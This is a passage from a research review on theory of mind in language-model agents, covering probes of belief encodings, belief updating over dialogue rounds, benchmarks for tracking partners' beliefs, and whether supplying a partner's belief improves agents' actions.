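To help decide between the two interpretations, the researchers could ask an outsider with no stake what the conversation suggests about A's priorities. If A's answer matched B's belief no more often than the outsider's did, there would be no sign that A was modelling B in particular. A stronger test is possible if B tends to assume that A shares its priorities. An agent with a good model of B should then expect B's mistakes to lean towards B's own priorities, whereas an agent that only summarises the conversation would not.

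These results also concern a narrow range of mental states. The hidden states were preferences, and agents could be mistaken only about each other's preferences. Nothing made an agent repeatedly apply a faulty rule, as a booking agent that misreads dates would. The study is therefore better evidence about reading a partner through conversation than about diagnosing misconceptions. Its results also depend on one reader model. The effect of the reader's own points was similar whichever model family negotiated in which seat, at 13.8 to 17.5 percentage points, but another reader might project less.

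### What a report may leave out

These scores all depend on what the reader wrote, and a model may encode more about its partner than it reports. Researchers test for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input:

ŷ = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is a list of activations, and w and b are numbers fitted to examples with known correct answers. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the classifier also works on new examples, a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations.

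Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) applied this method to Mistral-7B as it read BigToM stories. The activations of most attention heads, the components that move information between words, were useless for predicting what the main character believed, but those of a group in the middle layers predicted it with more than 80% accuracy. Mistral's own answers to questions about a character's false belief were correct only 33% of the time. Shifting the activations in a direction found by a probe raised this to 66%, although accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The model therefore had relevant information that its ordinary answers did not reflect.

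Such information may not be stable. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, encodings of other people's beliefs shift when a prompt is reworded in ways that should not matter, while encodings of the facts are fairly steady.

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how larger models use what they encode, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Llama-3-70B marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses these marks to find the right drink earlier in the text. The researchers replaced the model's internal pointer to the second drink with a pointer to the first, taken from a parallel story. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", although the parallel story's answer was "tea", because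 the model followed the new pointer to the first drink in the original story.

In these stories, a narrator states who did what, and sometimes who saw it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied facts that models had to infer. Three open models played games in which an opponent's strategy, card or identity was hidden. They saw the rules, the record of play and, in one game, one-word clues from the other players. Linear probes recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models' stated answers in four of five comparisons. In the fifth, which involved guessing a secret word, the researchers had to use a cruder decoding method.

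A probe that succeeds may be doing the inference itself instead of finding it in the model. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of classifier directly on the record of the game. This classifier did nearly as well as the probe at estimating an opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past moves. But it stayed near chance on two harder problems, so the models must have done some of the inference on those. Even so, an opponent's card or strategy is a fact about the opponent, not a false belief it holds.

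Evidence from actual dialogues is less encouraging. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, took activations from a model that had read a negotiation, inserted them into a second copy of the model, and asked that copy what each party believed. In two models with seven and eight billion parameters, the decoded beliefs were right at most 28% of the time, compared with baselines of 20 to 27%. On persuasion dialogues, they were less accurate than the baseline. Both models are small, and failing to decode a belief doesn't prove that it is absent. But these results give no sign that the models held many accurate beliefs they failed to report.

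Steele and colleagues warn that even a successful intervention can change a model's answer without acting on the mechanism the model normally uses, so they ran additional checks on theirs.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaires might miss what guided the agents' moves, but point out that the poor deals are evidence that does not depend on the questionnaires. If the agents had privately recognised that both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, they would have had every reason to agree on that outcome. This reply is only partly convincing, because a model can encode information and fail to act on it.

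Researchers could extend the projection experiment by training a linear probe to read the partner's top priority from the reader's activations. They could then compare the results when the reader's own points match the partner's and when they are opposed. If the decoded priority stayed the same while the priority the reader stated shifted, the reader would have understood its partner and projected only when it answered. If both shifted, the reader's own preferences would already have affected how it read the conversation.

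## Whether accuracy rises over successive rounds

Suppose the ordering agent has two explanations for its partner's errors and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each reply is three times as probable under the true explanation as under the false one. Written in odds, Bayes' rule becomes a multiplication:

odds after n replies = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is the probability of a reply under the true explanation divided by its probability under the false one, with both probabilities conditional on the earlier replies. If each L is 3, the odds of the true explanation go from 1 to 3, 9 and 27, so its probability rises from 50% to 75% after one reply, 90% after two and about 96% after three.

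If the partner just repeats its first message, as it would under either explanation, L is 1 and the probabilities don't change. If later replies are only partly repetition, L falls between 1 and its value for an independent reply. Suppose a reply favours the true explanation three times in four, but each reply after the first has an even chance of copying the one before. For a second matching reply, L is then (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 1.4. After three matching replies, the probability of the true explanation is 85%, compared with 96% if the replies were independent.

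These figures also assume that every reply points to the right explanation. If each reply independently has a one-in-four chance of pointing to the wrong one, even a perfect reasoner's best guess is right 75% of the time after one reply, 84% after three and 90% after five. A slow rise in accuracy is therefore not by itself a sign of bad reasoning.

Real agents can do worse than a perfect reasoner for at least four reasons. The partner's replies may overlap in content, its belief may change when somebody corrects it, the agents may drift into agreement, and a model may use a long dialogue history poorly.

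### Replies that overlap

People who describe what they want tend to repeat themselves. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) used a game in which one player had hidden preferences about eight features of flights, such as the airline and the price. In each of up to six rounds, this player could describe the best of three flights to a partner. A program then estimated the preferences from the descriptions and the flights on offer.

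Players sometimes stated a preference ("anything but american") and sometimes only identified a flight, which is indirect evidence because that flight suited their preferences better than two others. They kept mentioning the features they cared about most, so their stated preferences overlapped from round to round, but the flights they identified continued to provide evidence about features they hadn't mentioned. A program that used both kinds of evidence chose the right flight in 59.1% of new sets of three, compared with 57.8% for one that used only stated preferences. The difference was small but generally grew with the number of descriptions. An agent restricted to dialogue can get similarly varied evidence by changing its questions.

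Models can also fail to learn from replies that contain new information. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a similar flight task in which the assistant saw a simulated user's choices but no descriptions. A program applying Bayes' rule picked the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Over the same rounds, Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 40% to 42%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%, and Llama 3 70B from 45% to 58%. People rose from 39% to 47%. Extending the task to 30 rounds did not meaningfully improve the models' accuracy.

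Training helped a great deal. After fine-tuning on examples of the Bayesian program's guesses, Gemma 2 9B scored 57% after one round and 76% after five. It reached only 61% when trained on examples of an assistant that always knew the right answer. The Bayesian program's early guesses were often wrong, but imitating them apparently taught the model to stay uncertain and revise its guesses.

These models are one or two generations old, and newer ones that reason at length probably infer more from each reply. In *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions models drew from evidence but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to gather. A stronger agent may therefore still waste rounds on questions like 63 − 48, which could not distinguish between the two subtraction errors.

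An agent should not become more confident after a round that teaches it nothing. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models clues to a secret object or city and sometimes replacing a clue with filler, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes." The paper also compared confidence with accuracy as real clues accumulated. In the guess-the-object game, Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly about a third of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 60 percentage points. Most of that gap must be overconfidence, since accuracy was so low.

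Asking the model whether the clues so far ruled out every other answer worked better than asking how confident it was, and distinguished real clues from filler more reliably. The same approach would suit inferring a partner's beliefs, by asking the model whether a different belief could explain everything the partner has said. But the secret in these games was a fact, and nobody held a false belief about it.

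### A belief that moves

Suppose the ordering agent is 96% sure that its partner reads dates month first. It then explains the supplier's format, and it expects such explanations to work half the time. Before the partner replies, the agent should lower its estimate to 48%. The partner's earlier replies are good evidence of what it believed before the explanation, but not of whether the explanation worked. An agent that treats the belief as fixed will stay at 96% and will often be wrong.

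Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, built a test called DToM-Track for beliefs that change during a conversation. A language model first writes a schedule of belief changes and a scenario with two characters who each have private information. In one scenario, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, but the manager knows that it requires 24 hours' notice. Llama 3 70B then plays both characters. Before each line, the speaker writes a thought that the other character does not see, such as "I believe that...".

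At the scheduled turn, the speaker receives the old belief, the new one and the kind of change. It must put the new belief in its private thought and signal the change aloud with a phrase such as "Actually" or "I just realized". A model checks each conversation for the planned changes, and the researchers discard any conversation in which it doesn't find them all.

Six models answered multiple-choice questions about the finished conversations. Guessing would give 25%.

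| Question | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the belief change? | 67.5% | 47.2% | 77.8% |
| What does the character believe now? | 63.9% | 55.0% | 71.3% |
| What is one character wrong about in the other's mind? | 44.7% | 34.0% | 59.2% |
| What did the character believe before the change? | 27.7% | 12.1% | 40.9% |

The models identified current beliefs fairly well but did little better than guessing on earlier ones, even though the question told them at which turn the belief changed. Two small Llama models scored 12 and 16%, worse than guessing, which suggests they favored a particular wrong answer. That answer was probably the current belief, which is among the wrong options in the paper's example. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to recency bias, the tendency to favor recent information over earlier information.

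Forgetting a partner's earlier belief would make a misconception harder to diagnose. If the booking agent wrongly accepts that the part comes on 3 April and then misreads 05/06 as 6 May, an observer who has forgotten the first error could take the second for a slip rather than a sign of a faulty rule.

The test has several weaknesses as evidence about dialogue. The models read finished transcripts and did not take part. Phrases like "Actually" make a change easy to spot, and more than half of the questions concern intentions or desires, not beliefs. It is also unclear from the paper whether the models could read the characters' private thoughts. If they could, a high score on current beliefs would show only that they could find the sentence stating the belief. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, are much less capable than the best current ones.

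A partner can also change its mind without announcing it. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds and, after each round, asked each agent for its own answer in a separate call hidden from the others. In one condition, three agents kept asserting the same wrong answer. The other seven gave that answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in only 19.7% of their messages. More often they ignored the claim or hedged. A listener who counted only open endorsements would have badly underestimated how many agents had changed their minds.

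### Estimates that lean towards the speaker

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tracked how the estimates of seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, changed after each piece of evidence. At each turn, they asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. They rotated the options so that the order could not affect the result.

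The simplest task was to watch 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias starts out equally likely, the best estimate of the chance of heads is

(1 + h) / (2 + t)

after h heads in t flips, so two heads in eight flips give 0.30. The models moved in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too close to the middle, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

In another task, the models saw 50 film ratings and had to decide which of four types of viewer had given them. Larger models put more probability on the right type as ratings accumulated. But Llama 70B's predictions of the viewer's rating of another film were further from the Bayesian answer than Llama 3B's, although its judgments of the viewer's type were closer. The Bayesian calculation used more detailed information than the models had, which explains some of the distance but not why the larger model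 did worse on one question and better on the other.

The remaining tasks used conversation. In one, a simulated patient either described symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or clung to a self-diagnosis. The model saw only the patient's messages and its own replies, and had to infer which of the four styles the patient was using. The smallest models stayed near chance, but the strongest assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the right style by the middle of the conversation. This is good evidence that a model can learn about a speaker over successive rounds from messages alone.

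However, recognizing a patient's style of speaking is different from inferring a belief. Patients who had diagnosed themselves could be mistaken about their illness, which is close to a misconception, but Samanta and colleagues did not ask the models what those patients thought they had. Although the models learned about the patient's style, their estimates of how urgently the patient needed care hardly improved over the conversation.

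Taking part in a conversation also seems to bias a model towards the speaker. The researchers used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models either read a post piece by piece or acted as an adviser to a simulated poster who told them the story in chat. They gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they took part in the conversation. The bias was strongest early on, when the evidence was ambiguous. It shrank in larger models as more facts came out, but tended to persist in smaller ones. Another model rewrote the posts as chat messages, which may account for some of the difference.

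Such a drift can make belief accuracy look better than it is. An agent that comes to share its partner's false belief can describe that belief correctly by stating its own, so its score rises even though it no longer notices that the partner is wrong. The MindForge expert that accepted the need for an axe may have made this mistake. To detect it, an experimenter has to record both what the agent believes and what it thinks its partner believes.

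### What a long history does

More conversation can also make a model less accurate about plain facts. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models dialogues of 100 turns in which a user reported events and asked a question at every turn. The models had to track a budget, the stock in several warehouses, the volumes in laboratory containers or a chain of project milestones, rather than a partner's beliefs. For example, the user might report that a warehouse had received 40 crates, then ask how many it now held. A program calculated the correct answers.

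With the full transcript, accuracy was about 0.6 in the first five turns, between 0.25 and 0.31 in turns 6 to 20, and about 0.1 after that. When a program replaced the transcript with an exact summary of the current state, accuracy after turn 20 was between 0.65 and 0.71. Harder questions cannot explain the drop, because late accuracy with the transcript was only 0.10 to 0.14 even in dialogues that stayed easy throughout. In those same dialogues, late accuracy with the summary was 0.82 to 0.86.

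The summary shortened the text, removed the model's earlier replies and supplied the correct state, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped. Şenol also ran a narrower test with 48 mathematics problems that arrived in pieces. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of them when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own earlier replies. This result fits the idea that models build on their own early mistakes, although keeping the replies also makes the text longer.

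GPT-4o-mini's replies showed no sign that its accuracy had collapsed in the long dialogues. Its repeated attempts at the same turn became slightly more alike as its accuracy fell. An agent that describes its partner the same way in every round may likewise be consistently wrong.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to an agent's model of its partner's beliefs. They fit the finding that several open models judged learners' replies less accurately when they saw the whole tutoring conversation. But the three models in the long dialogues were not the strongest available, and with a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, even the hardest questions were too easy for the study's purposes. The remedy is also hard to copy, because a program can verify a stock level, but an agent restricted to dialogue has nothing that can verify its record of what its partner believes.

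Agents that discard the history have nothing to build on. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three Claude agents played 100 hands of poker per session. In half of the 20 sessions, the agents could write notes and read them in later hands. A language model rated the agents' descriptions of their opponents from 0 (no opponent model) to 5 (reasoning about what an opponent thinks of the agent). Agents with notes typically used labels such as "aggressive player" within the first seven hands and predicted behaviour in particular situations by hands 8 to 15. Many reached 5 by about hand 20. Agents without notes stayed at 0 in every session, whether or not they had received advice on poker strategy.

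The contrast is striking, but the two groups also received different instructions. Agents with memory were invited to write notes and the others were told not to, so those with memory were also encouraged more to describe their opponents. Lin and Hou suggest adding a condition in which agents reflect on their opponents but cannot keep what they write.

More sophisticated notes were not clearly more accurate. Of 56 labels compared with how the opponents actually played, 31 were in the right direction, about as many as chance would produce. Agents did write more emphatic notes about opponents whose play was more unusual. Since all three players ran on the same model, there may have been few real differences to find. The notes described opponents' habits, based on their play, so the study did not test whether agents can infer false beliefs from conversation.

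### The missing measurement

No published study appears to score an agent's model of its partner against the partner's actual misconception after every round of a live dialogue. Among the closest studies, Li and colleagues questioned their reader only about finished negotiations, and Huang and colleagues recorded private beliefs after every round but did not ask any agent what another believed. MindForge reports success rates by round, but these measure completed tasks. *BEDA* (2025), a system that estimates a partner's beliefs before choosing what to say, illustrates growing accuracy with a single example dialogue.

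The closest work on beliefs over time involves people, as the MINDCRAFT games did. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) recorded groups of four building a Lego structure. Three members each saw a picture of one side and had to guide the fourth. Language models then received annotated speech, gestures and building moves, and had to infer step by step what the group had come to agree on. This was difficult for the models. However, they were inferring shared beliefs rather than one person's mistaken belief, and they received much more than dialogue.

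The missing experiment would start with a partner that can't recalculate its way out of a faulty rule, such as the booking agent's way of reading dates. After each round, the experimenter would privately ask the partner a new test question, such as how it reads 07/08, and ask the agent to predict the answer. Both questions should go to separate copies of the agents, so that asking them does not alter the conversation. Belief accuracy after round t is then

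Aₜ = (number of test answers predicted correctly after round t) / (number of test questions)

The count should include only questions the partner answers wrongly at that point. Otherwise, an agent could score well by assuming its partner is always right. Predicting the exact wrong answer also meets the strict standard that Brown and VanLehn set for subtraction bugs.

The partner's private answers would show whether it still had the misconception. Researchers could then plot accuracy separately for partners that kept the misconception and partners that dropped it. For the second group, the agent should also have to say whether the partner has changed its mind, since there are no wrong answers left to predict.

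If accuracy rises over successive rounds, two comparisons would help explain why. Researchers could replace some informative replies with filler to test whether accuracy depends on evidence or only on the number of rounds. They could also ask the agent for its own answers to the test questions, to see whether it has adopted the partner's rule. If the set of possible rules is small, researchers could calculate how accurate a perfect reasoner would be after the same replies.

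The experiment would be large but feasible. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take nearly 400 dialogues per round, if each round used separate dialogues with one test question each. Following the same dialogues from round to round would probably take fewer. *MisconceptDialogue* contains more than 5,000 tutoring dialogues with simulated students, but this experiment would need students that give up their mistaken beliefs less easily.

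## Inferring a belief, being told it and acting on it

An agent that has worked out what its partner believes still has to decide what to do about it. If the ordering agent knows that its partner wrongly expects the part on 4 March, it can correct the date or let a technician turn up a month early. Either way, the agent would get full marks on a test that covers only what the partner believes.

In a 2025 position paper, Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguished literal theory of mind, which is reporting another's belief when asked, from functional theory of mind, which is acting suitably on that belief. An agent can report a belief correctly and still fail to act suitably on it. It can also act well without knowing what its partner believes, as an ordering agent might if it always writes months in words.

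### What a supplied belief can show

An agent can fail a task because it misjudged what its partner believes, or because it judged correctly and then chose badly. Researchers can't separate these causes from the score alone, but they can learn more by telling the agent what its partner actually believes. If the agent then does better, trouble inferring the belief was limiting its performance. If it still fails, the problem is in how it uses the belief or plans its actions.

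Suppose an agent infers its partner's belief correctly in a share p of cases. It succeeds at rate a when it acts on the correct belief and at rate w when it acts on a wrong one. Then

success unaided = p · a + (1 − p) · w

success with the belief supplied = a

gain = (1 − p)(a − w)

If p is 0.6, a is 0.9 and w is 0.5, the agent succeeds 74% of the time unaided and 90% with the belief supplied, a gain of 16 percentage points.

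The gain can be zero even for an agent that is bad at inference, because a and w may be equal, perhaps because the task doesn't depend on the partner's belief or because the agent ignores the information. Telling the agent a belief the partner doesn't hold, as a further control, measures a − w. In the tutoring experiment, tutors with a wrong diagnosis did as well as tutors with the right one, so better inference could not have raised their scores.

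The formula also assumes that supplying the belief changes only what the agent knows. Being told the belief also draws the agent's attention to the partner and saves it from having to infer the belief, so an agent that could have inferred it correctly may still do better when told it.

### Households and calendars

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed use of this control. In its household tasks, a model coordinates two people, Alice and Bob, who have to move objects around a simulated house. The model can assign someone an object to move, pass on information or send someone to explore. An assignment must name the place where the assigned person thinks the object is.

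False beliefs matter in these tasks. A simple script that prioritized people's beliefs completed 42 of 43 tasks, while one that relied on the objects' true locations completed 13. But a script that explored first completed 39, so a coordinator can also succeed by making sure its partners find things out.

The table shows how often each model was right about where Alice and Bob thought each object was. It also shows how many of 40 matched tasks each model completed with and without Alice and Bob's actual beliefs in its prompt.

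| Model | Beliefs right | Tasks completed unaided | Tasks completed with beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 95.0% | 100.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B gained most, rising from 22 completed tasks to 30. This suggests that difficulty inferring the partner's belief had limited its score, but Yin and colleagues ran each condition only once. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The three strongest models had little room to improve, and their totals changed by only one or two tasks.

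Qwen3.5-9B had a problem that information about beliefs could not solve. In 35 of 40 runs under each condition, it never assigned anyone anything and mostly kept sending people to explore. When a separate question gave it people's actual beliefs and asked where one person thought an object was, it answered correctly 216 times out of 218, but that question is easy because the answer is already in the prompt.

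Claude completed 95% of the tasks although it was wrong about more than a quarter of the beliefs. When a person didn't know where an object was, Claude said so only 48% of the time, perhaps because it assumed the person knew things that only Claude knew. These errors had little effect on task completion, probably because a coordinator can make up for them by sending messages and exploring.

Gemini is the clearest example of a model that can report a belief but doesn't always use it. It correctly reported all of Alice's and Bob's beliefs at 203 of 218 points in the household stories. But at 26 of those 203 points, it named the wrong place when asked separately to complete an assignment for one of them. When the prompt included the beliefs, it got all 218 assignments right.

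The scheduling tasks require more planning. Five agents each have a calendar with sixteen slots, and the model must work out the best schedule of five meetings from each agent's point of view. In one story, agent B learns that its commitment in slot 8 can no longer be moved, and tells only agent D. Agent A doesn't know about the change, so the correct answer for A is a plan that still moves the commitment, even though that plan would fail in reality.

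On 91 matched stories, Claude correctly reported everything the agents believed about the calendars in all 455 cases, but only 309 of its plans (67.9%) were optimal. Yin and colleagues found that a planner that ignored the agents' beliefs and gave everyone the best plan for the real calendars would still be optimal from the agent's own point of view in 96.1% of cases. Most of Claude's errors must therefore be ordinary planning errors rather than failures to use beliefs. Plans based on the agents' beliefs and plans based on the real calendars differed in cost in only 19 cases. All 19 of Gemini's plans for these cases were optimal, compared with 10 each for Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol.

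Supplying the beliefs as text still raised Claude's optimal plans from 232 to 259 out of 335 on a matched set of stories. Claude had made almost no false inferences, so the benefit must have come from something other than correcting them, such as having the relevant calendars in one place. Plans that broke a constraint the agent knew about fell from 65 to 33, while plans that were workable but not optimal rose slightly, from 38 to 43. GPT-6.1 Sol and the two larger Qwen models produced slightly fewer optimal plans when given the beliefs.

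All six models had an easier task than an agent restricted to dialogue. They read a full log of events, including events that Alice and Bob never saw, and the rules stated how people form beliefs. To work out a belief, the models had to track who had seen or heard what. The false beliefs were out of date rather than the result of applying a faulty rule. With dialogue alone, p would probably be lower, and supplying the belief could help more.

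### Saying and doing under limited communication

Agents in Juneja, Lu and colleagues' *EnactToM* (2026) see much less. Each of its 300 tasks puts a small team of agents in a simulated house, where every agent has private information, can't enter some rooms and may send only a few messages. Before accepting a task, the researchers check that agents can complete it when they all know everyone's private information, so an inability to handle objects shouldn't explain the failures.

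Each task has goals written in a formal language with a knowledge operator K. If φ is the fact that a bowl is on the table, K_B(φ) means that agent B knows it, and K_A(K_B(φ)) means that agent A knows that B knows it. An agent counts as knowing a fact once it has observed the fact or received it in a message. The functional measure is whether the team achieves the physical goals. For the literal measure, the agents answer questions at the end about what other agents know, and these questions come from the K statements.

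In one failed task, only agent 0 knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43, but it couldn't enter the kitchen, where the cabinet was. It did its own jobs without telling anyone. Agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and sent agent 2 there with the frame. Agent 0 named the right cabinet at turn 16, six turns after agent 2 had put the frame on the wrong one.

None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three runs, but on average they passed 45.0% of the belief questions. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap, because the first requires success in all three runs and the second is an average over single runs. The table gives single-run averages for both measures. These averages appear to cover 40 tasks per split, judging by the percentages.

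| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions passed | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
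| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

On the hard tasks, every model was far better at reporting than at acting. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. On the standard tasks, however, both Gemini models acted better than they reported. If agents can complete tasks while failing questions about their partners' knowledge, then success doesn't always require the ability those questions measure.

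Oddly, all seven models did better on the belief questions in the hard set than in the standard set, and Gemini-Pro's score more than doubled. The hard set's belief questions seem to be easier, even though its tasks are harder to complete. The selection process may have contributed to this. The researchers generated new tasks by showing a model examples, most of which earlier models had failed to complete, and they raised the share of failures from 80% for the standard set to 90% for the hard set. This selects for tasks that are hard to complete but not for belief questions that are hard to answer, so it would tend to widen the gap between acting on a belief and reporting it.

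The agents answered the belief questions at the end of a task, after reading every message sent to them. By then an agent may know that its partner lacked a fact, even if it didn't know this when the fact would have helped. Asking the same question just before each message would show whether the agent failed to use a belief or hadn't yet formed it.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. Some agents sent their few messages to the wrong partner, and others asked a partner to act in a room it couldn't enter. These are failures of functional theory of mind, but they don't show that the agent had the right belief and ignored it. Juneja and colleagues tested only models older than the best ones in Yin and colleagues' study, and for three models they counted missing runs as failures.

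### Beliefs inferred from play

A simpler game lets researchers directly compare a model's own inference with a supplied belief. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), a model plays repeated hide-and-seek with two possible actions. The seeker wins a point by choosing the same action as the hider and loses a point otherwise. The opponent is a program that forms an explicit belief about what the model will do next, so the researchers know that belief exactly. The model sees past moves and points but exchanges no messages.

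Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. It chose the best action 36 times when it had to infer the opponent's belief itself, and 52 times when the prompt stated the opponent's actual belief. It chose worse with a belief taken from another match than with its own estimate, so the improvement came from the content of the belief and not just from having one in the prompt.

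Giving GPT-5.4 the true belief reduced its expected loss from bad choices by 0.187 points per decision (95% interval 0.105 to 0.270) compared with using its own estimate, and by 0.296 points compared with using a shuffled belief. The model's own inference therefore gave it about 37% of the advantage of a true belief over a shuffled one, though that percentage is very rough because there were only six matches.

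In a separate set of 24 matches, GPT-5.4's estimates of the opponent's belief were less accurate than a constant guess of 50% (mean squared error of 0.027 versus 0.013). Asking the model to state the opponent's belief before predicting the opponent's next move didn't reliably improve the prediction.

GPT-5.4 could do the calculation when the researchers told it the opponent's exact learning rule, and 52 of its 54 predicted probabilities were within 0.001 of the true value. Without being told, it had to infer the rule from moves that several rules could explain. A listener trying to identify a misconception has a similar problem.

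Using the supplied belief takes only one step in this game, because a hider that expects the model to choose one action will tend to choose the other. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.4 can use a correct belief when its implication is simple.

### Preferences that bring no advantage

Bargaining requires many more steps. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as the price, colour and warranty. The researchers gave neither side, one side or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted, and ran 100 negotiations under each condition. The agents were copies of Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

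An agent that knows the other side's preferences should be able to give way on terms it cares little about and ask for something valuable in return. The two sides' combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 when neither side was informed to 1.148 when both were, with each side able to score at most 1. But when only the seller knew the buyer's preferences, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side was informed.

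In their written reasoning, the models identified their partner's priorities early and accurately. But they tended to offer the partner what it wanted without getting enough in return, and the final deals depended more on the first price mentioned than on what either side valued. Requiring an agent to name a concession and a demand before each offer made individual turns look more strategic but didn't make the deals more efficient.

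Cosentino and colleagues' result is another reason to doubt that poor deals are a sign of poor inference, which is how Li and colleagues interpreted them in *Mind or Message?*. Better inference might not have improved those deals much.

### Writing down the partner's mental state

Some systems get better results when they describe their partner before speaking. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Sotopia, a simulation in which two agents with private goals hold a conversation. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. Another model rates how far each agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10.

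In the simplest version, before writing each message, the agent writes down what it and its partner believe, want, intend, feel or know. On the 14 hardest scenarios, this raised four models' average goal scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-7B's score, for example, rose from 5.26 to 5.86.

ToMAgent adds training. The model writes two descriptions of the mental states in a conversation and two possible messages for each. A simulation then continues the conversation for up to four turns after each message, and another model scores how well both agents achieve their goals. Hwang and colleagues keep the descriptions and messages that lead to the best scores and fine-tune the model on them. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 6.32 on the hard scenarios, compared with 5.70 when trained on the successful messages alone, so the descriptions contributed something. The other two models they trained showed a similar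 advantage.

The gains don't show that the descriptions were accurate. The selection rewards descriptions that lead to good outcomes, and a false description can do that. If an agent wrongly infers that its partner is cold, it may suggest taking turns with the blanket, which could satisfy the partner anyway. Hwang and colleagues say they don't try to recover a single true mental state. But the partners' private goals were on record, so the researchers could at least have checked the agent's inferences about them. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the model saw its partner's private goal during training.

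Better planning could explain much of the improvement. As conversations grew longer, the untrained model's goal scores fell, apparently because it kept repeating the same argument, while ToMAgent's scores kept rising. Writing a new description before each turn may simply stop an agent from repeating itself. A control could replace each description with one from another conversation, as Xie and colleagues did with beliefs.

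### Choosing what to say from what the partner knows

*BEDA* includes a control of this kind. The system starts from a fixed list of statements relevant to the conversation. One small trained network estimates the probability that each statement is true, and another estimates the probability that the partner knows it. A program then selects statements that meet a condition, and a language model writes a message around one of them. For cooperation, a statement E qualifies if

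P(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P(partner knows E) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. For competition, the second condition becomes P(partner does not know E) ≥ 1 − ε. In one game, a homeowner tries to steer a burglar away from the container that holds a watch. The homeowner can do so by truthfully mentioning something suspicious about that container.

The researchers compared the full system with the language model alone and with a version that used random beliefs. In the burglar game, averaged over seven models, the homeowner succeeded in 56.9% of games with no belief estimates, 58.8% with random beliefs and 68.3% with estimated beliefs. In a cooperative game where two agents look for a mutual friend, the averages over five models were 48.7% with no belief estimates, 35.9% with random beliefs and 58.0% with estimated beliefs.

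Among results on systems that model their partner, these are the best evidence that accurate beliefs improve behaviour. Random beliefs barely helped in the first game and did harm in the second, so the extra structure alone can't explain the gains. The estimates were also fairly accurate, at about 89% and 90% in the two games.

How an agent uses the beliefs also seems to matter. The researchers also tested MindDial, an earlier system that gives the language model all the estimated beliefs and lets it decide how to use them. With GPT-4 in the cooperative game, MindDial succeeded 76.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% for GPT-4 alone and 82.5% for BEDA. However, MindDial and BEDA did not use the same belief estimates, which makes the comparison less informative.

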